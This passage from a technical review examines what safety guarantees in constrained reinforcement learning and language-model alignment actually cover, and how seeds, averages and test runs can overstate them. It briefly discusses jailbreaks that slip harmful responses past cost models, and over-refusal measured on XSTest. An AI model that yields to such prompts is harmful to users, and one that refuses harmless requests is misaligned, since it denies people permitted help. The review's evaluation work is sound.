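In the example the new average is 2.5, so the model fails. This is the expected-excess constraint that Moghimi and Ávila Pires used for robots, applied to a learned score with a budget of zero. Peng and colleagues prove that the original limit on every response is equivalent to a problem in which the penalty on this average can grow without bound. Their algorithm, RePO, caps the penalty, so the equivalence does not hold for the training they ran.

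RePO divides each batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. For safe responses, it trains only for helpfulness, since lowering their cost further would bring no benefit. For unsafe responses, it also penalises the cost, and the weight of this penalty never decreases during training.

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average score was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

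In the main experiment, two models were trained, and RePO was compared with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages.

| Original model | Method | Average cost score | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
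| Llama3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B is a clear example of safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Its average cost was far below zero, but the same cost model rated 23% of its responses unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe responses in every comparison.

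The abstract's claim of greater safety "across nearly all prompts" fits the 96% and 91%, but these figures come from the cost model that supplied the training signal. GPT-4 rated 28% and 31% of RePO's responses unsafe. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, because GPT-4 mostly judged responses to prompts from other datasets. Peng and colleagues define their strict form of safety by the cost model's score on the prompts in a dataset, so the definition doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses or prompts outside that dataset.

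### Back to a limit on every response

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the constraint that Dai and colleagues relaxed. They treat the reward of every unsafe response as minus infinity. If r is the reward, π_ref the model before this training, and β the strength of the pull towards π_ref, the best policy gives each safe response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

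and gives each unsafe response a probability of zero. This requires that π_ref already gives safe responses some minimum total probability for every prompt.

Kim and colleagues do not need to calculate these rewards. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. With a reward of minus infinity for unsafe responses, any safe response must beat any unsafe one. The method therefore edits the data:

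- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two change places.
- If both are unsafe, the method discards the pair.

Another setting widens the gap in probability between safe and unsafe responses. *BSO* (2026) describes it as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. That description is compatible with Kim and colleagues' proof that the setting leaves the best policy unchanged.

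SafeDPO trains directly on safety labels, without a learned cost model. Its zero-probability result therefore applies to responses labelled unsafe, and it covers truly unsafe responses only if the labels are accurate. The result also describes the ideal solution, which finite training on about 27,000 examples may not reach. A cost model rated about 97% of the trained model's test responses safe, while GPT-4 rated all of them safe.

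Human annotators judged responses to 100 test questions and gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943 and Safe RLHF 0.932. The difference is small, even though SafeDPO starts from a limit on every response and Safe RLHF from a limit on the average. Their helpfulness scores were also close, at 0.499 and 0.497, and both were far below the 0.868 of the model before safety training.

The theory gives no bound for prompts outside the training distribution, but Kim and colleagues tested some using XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 rated all of SafeDPO's responses to the unsafe prompts harmless, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, and Safe RLHF refused 3.2%. The results are encouraging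 evidence that the training carries over to new prompts, although XSTest does not test determined attacks.

### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, write that guarantees for each individual case are essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their training objective does not provide such a guarantee. It maximises

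E[r(x, y)] − λ max{E[c(x, y)] − d, 0}

where c is a cost score between 0 and 1 and λ is a fixed penalty. The formula resembles RePO's, but it takes the average before it removes negative values. With d = 0.5, two responses that score 0.1 and 0.8 have an average of 0.45 and incur no penalty. If the formula removed negative values first, the second response would incur one. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

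Pandit and colleagues' theorem bounds the expected score by d + ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of the reward. With R = 10 and λ = 30, the bound allows the expected score to exceed d by up to 0.33, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof also assumes that the safe comparison policy has a nonnegative expected reward. If rewards can range from −R to R, the same argument requires λ to be twice as large. In practice, they choose λ by experiment, without using R.

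An addition to the method does give a guarantee for single responses. The model generates N candidate responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ max{c(x, y) − d, 0}

If at least one candidate scores d or less, and λ is large enough, the chosen response scores at most d + ε. This holds for any prompt, including one unlike anything in training. But the most dangerous prompts are also the most likely to have no candidate that scores d or less. If each of ten candidates independently has a 50% chance of a safe score, all ten will be unsafe for about one in a thousand prompts. If the chance is 10%, all ten will be unsafe for about 35% of prompts.

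This guarantee is also about the cost model's score, and the cost model makes mistakes. In a test with 1,000 prompts, it passed 898 of the trained model's responses as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. Choosing among more candidates may not help, because it gives the method more chances to pick a response the cost model wrongly passed.

Different cost models can disagree widely. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model from Safe RLHF rated only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this partly to sensitive words, as when the cost model gave a refusal a worse score because it contained "dangerous" and "unethical". They also attribute it to training on comparisons, because ranking two safe responses raises the cost of the less harmless one, possibly past zero. In Peng and colleagues' test, which used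 other prompts, a cost model from Safe RLHF rated 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. A reported share of safe responses therefore means little unless the report also identifies the cost model and the prompts.

Pandit and colleagues tested their language model and Safe RLHF on 120 jailbreak prompts that were not in the training data. Their own cost model scored 106 of their language model's responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. They trained that cost model on only 2,500 examples, and they warn that their language model may not remain safe as jailbreaks evolve.

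## What do "with high probability" and "almost surely" cover?

"With high probability" can refer to chance during training or to chance during an episode. Suppose a company trains one policy, installs it in 1,000 delivery robots and relies on a theorem that guarantees safety with 95% probability. If the 95% refers to episodes, each robot may break the safety limit in about one delivery out of 20. If it refers to training, there is at least a 95% chance that the policy meets the guarantee in all 1,000 robots. Otherwise the training data produced a defective policy, and all 1,000 robots have the same defect.

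"Almost surely" means with probability one. Some claims of almost-sure safety hold only for an ideal solution that training approximates. A well-known survey also lists methods under "almost surely" even though the theorems for those methods allow a small probability of failure.

### A 95% guarantee about an average

The probability in the safety theorem of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Vignola and colleagues, refers to training. Their algorithm, SBSRL, learns without knowing the environment's dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy it runs during training meets the expected-cost limit. Liu and colleagues' definition of zero violation is similar.

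With δ = 0.025, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%. In up to 5% of training runs, the agent may use policies whose expected cost exceeds the budget, and the theorem does not limit by how much or for how many episodes. In the other runs, every policy's expected cost is within the budget, but the cost of a single episode can still exceed it. If the policies spread their costs like the erratic policy in the two-action example, a third of episodes would exceed the budget.

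The theorem does not even keep the overall average within the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and an episode can cost at most 100. Sound training runs can average 5 and failed ones 100, so the average over all runs and episodes can be as high as

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75

Chance can also enter through the choice of environment. In scenario optimisation, a related method, the designer draws possible environments from a distribution and obtains a design that fails in only a small share of them. The design may still fail in the one environment where the robot will work. Vignola and colleagues' theorem applies to that environment because it treats the true dynamics as fixed but unknown.

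### Where the 2δ comes from

SBSRL models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state with a margin of error for each prediction. Before training, the algorithm draws M random candidates for the true dynamics from this model. It may run a policy only if the policy's expected cost is at most d − Δ under every candidate, where Δ is a safety margin.

The proof requires that one candidate be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, and that the Gaussian process's margins of error hold throughout training. As data come in, the algorithm trims each candidate to fit within those margins, which cannot move the close candidate further from the true dynamics if the margins are correct. Each condition fails with probability at most δ, so the probability that either fails is at most 2δ. If both hold, the close candidate predicts any policy's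 expected cost to within Δ. A policy whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under that candidate therefore has a true expected cost of at most d.

The theorem rests on three assumptions about the problem:

- The random disturbances at each step are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution.
- The designer has an initial model of the dynamics and knows a bound on how far, and how irregularly, the true dynamics depart from it.
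- At least one policy stays below the expected-cost budget by a fixed amount under all the dynamics that this bound initially allows.

The number of candidates must also be large enough. If p is a lower bound on the probability that a single random candidate is close to the truth, the theorem requires

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

Vignola and colleagues used 30 candidates in their Gaussian process experiments. With δ = 0.025, that is enough only if p is at least 12%. But the candidate may have to be extremely close. For four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum step cost of 1 and disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula for the margin gives Δ = 200,000ζ, so keeping Δ to at most 1 requires one candidate to predict every variable to within 0.000005 for every state and action. A random candidate is very unlikely to do so unless the initial model is almost exact.

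Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of candidates can be large, and they report that far fewer are enough in practice. Their main experiments also used a faster sampling method that the theory does not cover. In a separate comparison on two simulated tasks, the sampling method from the theory led to no observed violations, again with 30 candidates. For a remote-controlled race car, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, and they state that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems". The cost on the car was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres that served as obstacles, so "safety" in this experiment did not mean avoiding all contact.

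### A high-probability guarantee for every step

A theorem with a δ can also cover every step of a run. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a rover exploring unfamiliar terrain on Mars. The rover may damage itself if it tries to climb a slope steeper than 30°, and it doesn't know the terrain's heights in advance.

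Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a small set of places the designer knows are safe. The rover takes noisy measurements and uses a Gaussian process to calculate a confidence interval for the safety of each place. It moves to a new place only if the lower ends of these intervals imply that the place is safe and a safe route leads there and back. Without a safe route back, the rover could drive into a crater it cannot leave.

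The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the rover's path is safe. The transitions are known and deterministic, so the only randomness is in the measurement errors. The probability that these errors lead the rover into even one unsafe state is at most δ. In the remaining cases the rover never enters an unsafe state, which is a much stronger guarantee than SBSRL's limit on expected cost.

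The confidence intervals have a half-width of √β standard deviations, with

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

after t measurements. B limits how irregular the terrain can be, and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about it. For 525 measurements and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 238,000γ. In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2. They explain that this aims at safety in each iteration separately, because a guarantee for all iterations together makes the rover very cautious. Small risks in separate iterations can add up to a large one over a long run, just as they do over the steps of an episode.

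The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. Turchetta and colleagues had set the slope limit at 25°, which left an extra margin below the 30° the rover could climb. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one stretch of terrain and from settings the theorem does not cover.

### How a small failure probability becomes "almost surely"

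Turchetta and colleagues omit the probability from their abstract, where they write that they prove complete exploration "without violating the safety constraint". Someone who reads only the abstract will take this as a certainty.

The survey by Wachi and colleagues makes this reading even more likely. A table groups methods by constraint formulation and lists SafeMDP under the almost-sure limit on the cost of each step. It also marks SafeMDP with a "C" and a "T", which the caption defines as safety guaranteed during training. Seven of the eight methods under this formulation have both marks.

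SafeMDP's theorem allows a failure probability of δ, but anyone who reads the heading and the "T" mark together will conclude that the method is safe with probability one while it learns. Grouping methods by the problem they address is still reasonable, and Wachi and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they describe methods marked "T" as trying to guarantee safety during training.

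*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) also belongs to this group. Its method estimates a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller reliably brings a system back to its target. As the agent collects data, it improves its model of the system and can enlarge the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the estimated region is "always" an inner approximation of the true one, so it contains no state from which the controller would fail. Because the estimate comes from a learned model, this claim can be true only while the model's error bounds hold.

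Dalal and colleagues introduced SafeLayer, another method in the group, in 2018. It corrects the agent's actions using a learned linear model of how they affect the constraints. The correction protects the real system only as far as the linear model is accurate, so a reader who sees the table's "T" should look for a bound on the model's error.

A theorem that holds for every positive δ does not imply safety with probability one. The designer can choose δ as small as they like, but the algorithm changes with δ. As δ approaches zero, SafeMDP's β and the width of its confidence intervals grow without limit. The rover can then no longer show that any new place is safe, so it stays in its starting area, where it is certain to be safe.

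### Sauté RL and the infinite penalty

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aim directly for probability one. They give the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough. Like Castellano and colleagues, they add the remaining budget, b, to the state. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent can never get back within the budget.

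Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost, such as the distance from a target position, instead of maximising reward. Their method leaves the task cost unchanged while b is zero or more and makes it infinite once b is negative. The limit is then part of the objective and no separate constraint remains, so the agent can learn with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The proof of almost-sure safety starts with a policy that minimises the new expected total cost, and assumes that this minimum is finite. If the policy exceeded the budget with any positive probability, however small, its expected total cost would be infinite, so it must stay within the budget with probability one. Among policies that do so, the new objective is the same as the original one, so this policy also has the lowest task cost among them.

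The argument is correct, but it assumes that some policy can stay within the budget with probability one at a finite task cost. If a gust of wind could push a robot into a hazard no matter what the robot did, every policy would have an infinite expected total and the theorem would not apply. For the same reason, Sootla and colleagues kept the hazards in fixed places in their Safety Gym experiments, since random layouts might have made some episodes impossible to solve.

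Computers cannot train with an infinite penalty, so in practice the agent receives a finite penalty n for each step after it exceeds its budget. The best policy may then accept a small enough risk of exceeding the budget. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 units of task cost but makes the agent exceed its budget with probability q, which would add 10,000 to its total cost. The expected penalty is 10,000q, so the best policy takes the shortcut whenever q is below 0.001. A larger finite penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

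Exact training with a finite penalty still gives a high-probability guarantee over episodes, by Markov's inequality. Let J be the expected task cost of the best policy that always stays within the budget, and suppose that every episode that exceeds the budget has a total cost of at least N. The best policy under the finite penalty has an expected total cost of at most J, because otherwise the always-safe policy would be better. It therefore exceeds the budget in at most a fraction J/N of its episodes, which is 0.5% when J = 50 and N = 10,000. However, N can be much smaller than the penalty for an early overrun, because an agent that exceeds the budget near the end of an episode is penalized for only a few steps.

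Sootla and colleagues prove that as the penalty n grows, the lowest achievable total rises towards its value under an infinite penalty. This convergence does not supply a finite n at which the best policy is safe with probability one. They stress that the infinite-penalty problem can be solved only approximately, and add that in some settings a large n may not give a good approximation.

### Larger penalties did not always help

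Sootla and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 100,000 on an agent that had to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to numerical problems, because the ordinary task cost of a step is between zero and one. The differences were small, and at least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget at every setting. But the theorem requires the penalty to be as large as possible, and very large penalties made training less reliable.

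In the same environment, an agent that was not told its remaining budget did not know how much it had spent, so it left part of the budget unused and performed the task much worse.

Sootla and colleagues also combined their method with three standard algorithms on a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum. They tested five seeds per algorithm for 100 episodes each, and no episode went over the budget. They describe these policies as safe "with probability 1", but the evidence is 500 episodes per algorithm, and they trained the policies with a finite penalty.

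The next table gives costs from episodes recorded during training on two other tasks, a robot arm that has to reach a target (Reacher) and a version of Point Goal. TRPO is the standard algorithm that the Sauté and Lagrangian versions here build on.

| Task and budget | Algorithm | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 10 | Sauté TRPO | 4.5 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
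| | CPO | 10.0 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Point Goal, 20 | Sauté TRPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| | CPO | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |

All six averages are within the budget, but only Sauté TRPO kept 99% of episodes within it. This is strong evidence that tracking the remaining budget makes individual episodes safer. Sauté TRPO's return on Point Goal was only slightly lower, at 2.77 compared with 2.96 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 2.93 for CPO.

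On Point Goal, at least 99% of Sauté TRPO's episodes had no cost, but the mean cost was 0.19. The remaining episodes, at most 1%, must therefore have averaged at least 19, close to the whole budget, so this result is not evidence of almost-sure safety. Sootla and colleagues also report that a few test episodes in Safety Gym broke the constraint. They state that their method does not address violations during training, so "almost surely safe" describes the policy that ideal training would produce, and an agent may exceed the budget any number of times while it learns. In their abstract, they rightly claim only that the method "moves us closer" to almost-sure safety.

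### Almost-sure safety for language models

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) extends Sauté RL to language models. The state is the prompt, the response so far and the remaining safety budget. A cost model scores the text for harm as the response grows, and a second model scores its helpfulness.

Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model generates several short continuations, InferenceGuard keeps the best ones, and the process repeats until the responses are complete. One version evaluates unfinished responses with a critic, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts how helpful the finished response will be and whether it will stay within the budget. A continuation that seems likely to exceed the budget receives a large fixed penalty.

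The safety theorem has the same form as the one for Sauté RL. If the penalty is infinite and an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget almost surely. Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is a weaker property. A probability of 0.999999 still allows about 1,000 unsafe responses in a billion, while probability one allows none. If a language model has a maximum response length, an almost-sure guarantee covers every response it can give to a prompt, as in other finite models.

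The assumption that a safe policy exists is mild, because a polite refusal would normally stay within the budget. The search is the weaker point, because it can choose only from responses the language model proposes. If none of them is within the budget, they all receive the same penalty. InferenceGuard then discourages the tokens that appeared in failed attempts, to make new candidates more varied. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a selection rule would eventually find a safe response does not establish how many samples it needs.

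The critic also falls well short of what the theorem requires. It learns from five responses per training prompt, all written by the original language model, so it predicts how that model would finish the text, whereas the theorem concerns the optimal policy. During the search, the critic accepts an unfinished response if it estimates a more than 50% probability of staying within the budget.

In the experiments, a response counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10. InferenceGuard met this limit for 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and for 100% from the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. About one Alpaca response in 11 was over the limit according to the cost model. InferenceGuard still had the highest safety rate for both models. Ji and colleagues also tested Lagrangian versions of other search methods, which weigh cost against helpfulness. They report that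 these versions could have a reasonable average cost but always failed to satisfy the constraint.

### What the cost model has to get right

Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the cost model's score stays within the budget. For this to mean that no response is harmful, every harmful response must score above 10. A harmful response that scores 9 is within the limit, and the optimal policy may choose it if it is more helpful than the alternatives. The cost model must also be right about every response the policy might give. An error on one response in a million has little effect on an average, but it makes an almost-sure claim about harm false. If the cost model instead scores refusals above 10, the search may find no acceptable answer to an unsafe prompt.

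The costs must not be negative either. Ji and colleagues call this a natural assumption, since harmful text should incur a penalty. But they take their cost model from Dai and colleagues, who trained it to give safe responses negative scores. Unless the implementation sets those scores to zero, a stretch of harmless text could refill the budget and offset harmful text elsewhere in the response. The proof would then fail, because it relies on an overspent budget staying overspent.

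Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, including whether their theoretical guarantees still hold against them. The theorem does not depend on who wrote the prompt, so the limit on the score would still apply to an optimal policy. But an attacker can look for prompts that lead to harmful responses with low scores, which the theorem does not rule out.

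## What do averages over seeds and finite test runs show?

Researchers can only estimate a policy's expected cost and violation rate, because they run a limited number of test episodes on policies from a handful of training runs, each with its own seed. Even a test with no violations leaves uncertain how often the tested policies would fail in further episodes, and how often further training runs would produce a worse policy. Five seeds and 1,500 episodes give fairly good evidence about the tested policies' failure rate, but weak evidence about how often training would produce a worse policy.

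### From episodes to a reported figure

Researchers usually turn raw costs into a printed result in several steps, and each step can hide something.

| Step | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Average the episodes of each seed | a few very costly episodes |
| Average the seeds | a seed whose policy is far over the budget |
| Smooth the training curve | short spikes in cost |
| Print the mean with a ± | whether the spread comes from all seeds or from one |

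Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with a cost budget of 25. On a racing task, they tested CPPOPID, which Tomilin and colleagues call PPOPID, with three seeds. The mean cost of 23.2 was within budget, but only one of the three policies was. The standard deviation of 9.75 implies that this policy averaged about 10 and the other two about 30. All three earned almost no reward, so nobody would deploy them, but competent policies could also have a mean cost within budget while most of them exceed it.

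Whether an algorithm appears to meet its budget can also depend on how much of training the cost is averaged over. On the same task, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean training cost of 20.9 in the last of 50 epochs (stages of training) and 41.4 over the last ten.

The ± can be a standard deviation, which measures how much results differ between seeds, or a standard error, which measures how precisely the seeds determine the mean. With five seeds, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation, so a reader who mistakes it for the standard deviation will think the results vary much less than they do.

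### Removing the extremes

OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes a case study of constraint violations during training. It plots the distribution of episode costs for seven algorithms on four tasks, with five seeds each. The text compares the algorithms by their "Extremes", defined as the maximum constraint violation. But the plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the maximum is most likely to be among those points.

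Suppose that 95% of episodes cost 10 and the other 5% cost 1,000. Over all episodes, the mean is 59.5 and the standard deviation is about 216. A filter that removes episodes more than three standard deviations above the mean therefore removes everything above about 707, and the largest cost left in the plot is 10. With two cost levels, this filter removes every high-cost episode whenever they make up less than a tenth of the total, however high their cost. By Cantelli's inequality, a tenth is also the largest share of episodes that can be three or more standard deviations above the mean.

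The filter may make the plots easier to read, and the ranking of the algorithms could well be the same without it. But the largest cost in the plots can be far below the largest cost in training.

### When two seeds drive a result

Tetteh and Fleming's main experiment used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, gives the agent a small bonus when the simulator's image matches descriptions of good driving. The table compares it with PPO-Lagrangian on the hardest of three traffic settings, with ten seeds per method and 50 test episodes per seed. A "catastrophe" is an episode whose cost is more than four times the budget.

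| Measure | PPO-Lagrangian | VLM-Safe-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 149.8 | 105.1 |
| Violation rate | 39.2% | 26.0% |
| Catastrophe rate | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Catastrophe rate, best seed | 14% | 6% |
| Catastrophe rate, worst seed | 60% | 40% |
| Episodes with no cost and a return below 20 | 5.2% | 28.6% |

The last row changes how we should read the others, because a car that hardly moves has no collisions and earns little, and more than a quarter of VLM-Safe-RL's episodes fit that description. Tetteh and Fleming found that these passive episodes were concentrated in two of the ten seeds. But even the two seeds with the fewest violations went over the budget in 10% and 16% of their episodes, so no two seeds can account for more than about 60% of the passive episodes. Some of the other policies must therefore have been passive at times too.

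The improvement is probably not due to these two seeds alone, since VLM-Safe-RL had the lower catastrophe rate in nine of the ten matched pairs of seeds. But its size is uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming trained the same method again with five seeds, the catastrophe rate was 27.6% instead of 19.4%. That difference of 8.2 percentage points is two thirds as large as the 12.2-point improvement over PPO-Lagrangian.

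### What a clean test supports

Suppose a policy goes over its budget in a share p of episodes. The probability that n independent test episodes are all within the budget is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would be even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

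p ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 3%. After 10,000, it could be as high as 0.03%. A researcher would need about three million clean episodes to support a claim of at most one violation per million episodes.

These bounds apply to the policies that the researchers tested. A similar calculation covers future training runs. If a share q of training runs produces an unsafe policy, the probability that five seeds all turn out safe is (1 − q)⁵. Setting this to 5% gives

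q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

If none of five seeds fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of future training runs is still about 45%. With ten seeds, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. It takes 59 seeds without a failure to lower it to 5%. More test episodes don't lower the bound, because they only give more information about the policies already trained.

A company that deploys one of the tested policies needs only the episode bound, calculated from that policy's own episodes. The seed bound matters to anyone who trains again, whether to update the policy, adapt it to another robot or reproduce a published method.

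Both calculations are valid only if the sample is fair. Tetteh and Fleming found that reusing one driving simulator for several episodes made each episode depend on earlier ones, so they created a new simulator for every episode. They also found that the test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so the results don't measure safety on unfamiliar roads.

A test can also use a different policy from the one the constraint covers. Researchers often train a random policy and then test a deterministic version, which always takes the policy's central action. For the delivery robot that tosses a coin between two routes, a deterministic version would take the same route every time, at a cost of 45 or 5 instead of an average of 25. On another of Tetteh and Fleming's tasks, the mean training cost with random actions was 25.6 for VLM-Safe-RL and 43.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. In tests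 with deterministic actions, the means were about 32 and 34, so most of the difference disappeared.

### What "near-zero violations" can contain

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) presents JointSAC, an algorithm that combines reward and safety in one value function. Rao and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem and under certain assumptions, the policy JointSAC converges to stays safe against every allowed disturbance. They acknowledge that this guarantee does not extend to the neural networks in their experiments, so the evidence for the trained policies comes from tests on 11 simulated tasks, in which an adversary pushed the robot's body during each episode. With five seeds and 300 episodes per seed, they report "near-zero safety violations", and the largest mean cost was 0.03 ± 0.08, on Hopper.

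In this version of Hopper, the robot has to move forward without falling. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and a fall ends the episode, so an episode's total cost should be 0 or 1. The mean cost is therefore the fraction of episodes with a violation, 3%.

The reported cost of 0.03 ± 0.08 implies that almost all the falls came from one seed, which the mean alone would not show. Each episode costs 0 or 1, so a mean of 0.03 implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 across episodes, and the 0.08 must instead be the standard deviation across the five seeds. The standard deviation of five nonnegative numbers is at most √5, or about 2.2, times their mean, and reaches that maximum only if four of them are zero. Here it is at least 2.1 times the mean, even allowing for rounding. One seed's policy therefore fell in about 50 of its 300 episodes, or one in six, and the other four policies fell in at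 most about three episodes in total.

So one of the five training runs produced a policy that most people would not call nearly free of violations. With one failure in five, the 95% upper bound on the share of training runs that produce such a policy is about 66%.

That bound assumes the seeds are a random sample, but Rao and colleagues chose seeds on which other algorithms had reportedly been stable. They also tuned the weight on the safety margin for each task, choosing the largest value that caused no violations or instability. Both choices are understandable when developing an algorithm, but they make the results less reliable for predicting how a new training run will behave.

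On seven of the 11 tasks, JointSAC's cost was 0.00 ± 0.00. Because of rounding, there could have been up to seven unsafe steps in 1,500 episodes on each of these tasks. Even if there were none, the violation rate could be up to 0.2% across the five policies together and up to 1% for any one of them. The share of future training runs that fail could be as high as 45%.

The comparison with other algorithms is more convincing. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 0.97, so it fell in almost every episode. A separate safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions, had a cost of 0.00 but earned only about a third of JointSAC's reward.

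### How few seeds distort comparisons

Much of the current concern about using few seeds goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that several widely cited improvements on a video game benchmark disappeared or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty. The survey also reports that they found an error rate above 50% for comparisons of averages from five runs. A rate of about 50% is unsurprising if researchers only check which average is higher, because a change with no effect will come out ahead about half the time.

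Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. That average makes performance comparisons more stable but summarizes safety poorly. For JointSAC's five seeds on Hopper, it would discard the one policy that often fell.

Averages are especially unstable when runs either succeed or fail outright. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a program for MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Each training run either solved the task, with a score of about −130, or failed with exactly −200. The average was −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, and neither is close to the score of any actual run. Two of the three runs in the smaller sample failed, compared with 20% in the larger one. If 20% is the true failure rate, two failures in three runs should occur about one time in ten.

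A standard formula estimates how many seeds a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/Δ²

seeds, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations across seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for already trained models, applies this kind of calculation to runs whose scores vary by five percentage points. A gain of five points then needs 16 seeds per method, and a gain of two points needs about 99.

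In Tetteh and Fleming's hardest traffic setting, catastrophe rates had standard deviations of 12.2 and 8.9 points across seeds. By the formula, about 12 seeds per method are needed to detect a difference as large as the one they reported, slightly more than the ten they used. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 72 seeds per method.

Yes-or-no results need even more seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory by the share of seeds that learn a task. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes 93 seeds, and detecting one of five points takes 369. Whether a seed produces a safe policy is also a yes-or-no result, so five or ten seeds can reveal only very large differences between two algorithms in how often they do so. More seeds also cannot make up for too few test environments. With 64 test maps, no number of seeds could meet one of the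 study's precision targets, because the choice of maps alone created too much uncertainty.

With three seeds per method, even a perfect separation is weak evidence. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so if the methods were equally good, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three runs of a given method beat all three runs of the other. In the easiest traffic setting that Tetteh and Fleming tested, VLM-Safe-RL had a higher catastrophe rate than PPO-Lagrangian with all three seeds, averaging 32.7% against 14.0%. Tetteh and Fleming treat this as an important adverse result, although three seeds are too few for an exact test to reach the usual significance level.

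### Which figures a paper should print

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from control engineering to reduce the swings in primal-dual training. The technique estimates disturbances in the cost and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier to compensate. The paper's main training results include the violation rate, the average size of violations and the average cost, each with a ± value.

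In the final results on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, two existing methods had average costs of 22.4 and 21.3. The method with the higher average cost had the lower violation rate, at 28% compared with 38%, so average cost alone does not show which method commits violations less often. A paper also needs to report the size of violations, which the rate does not measure.

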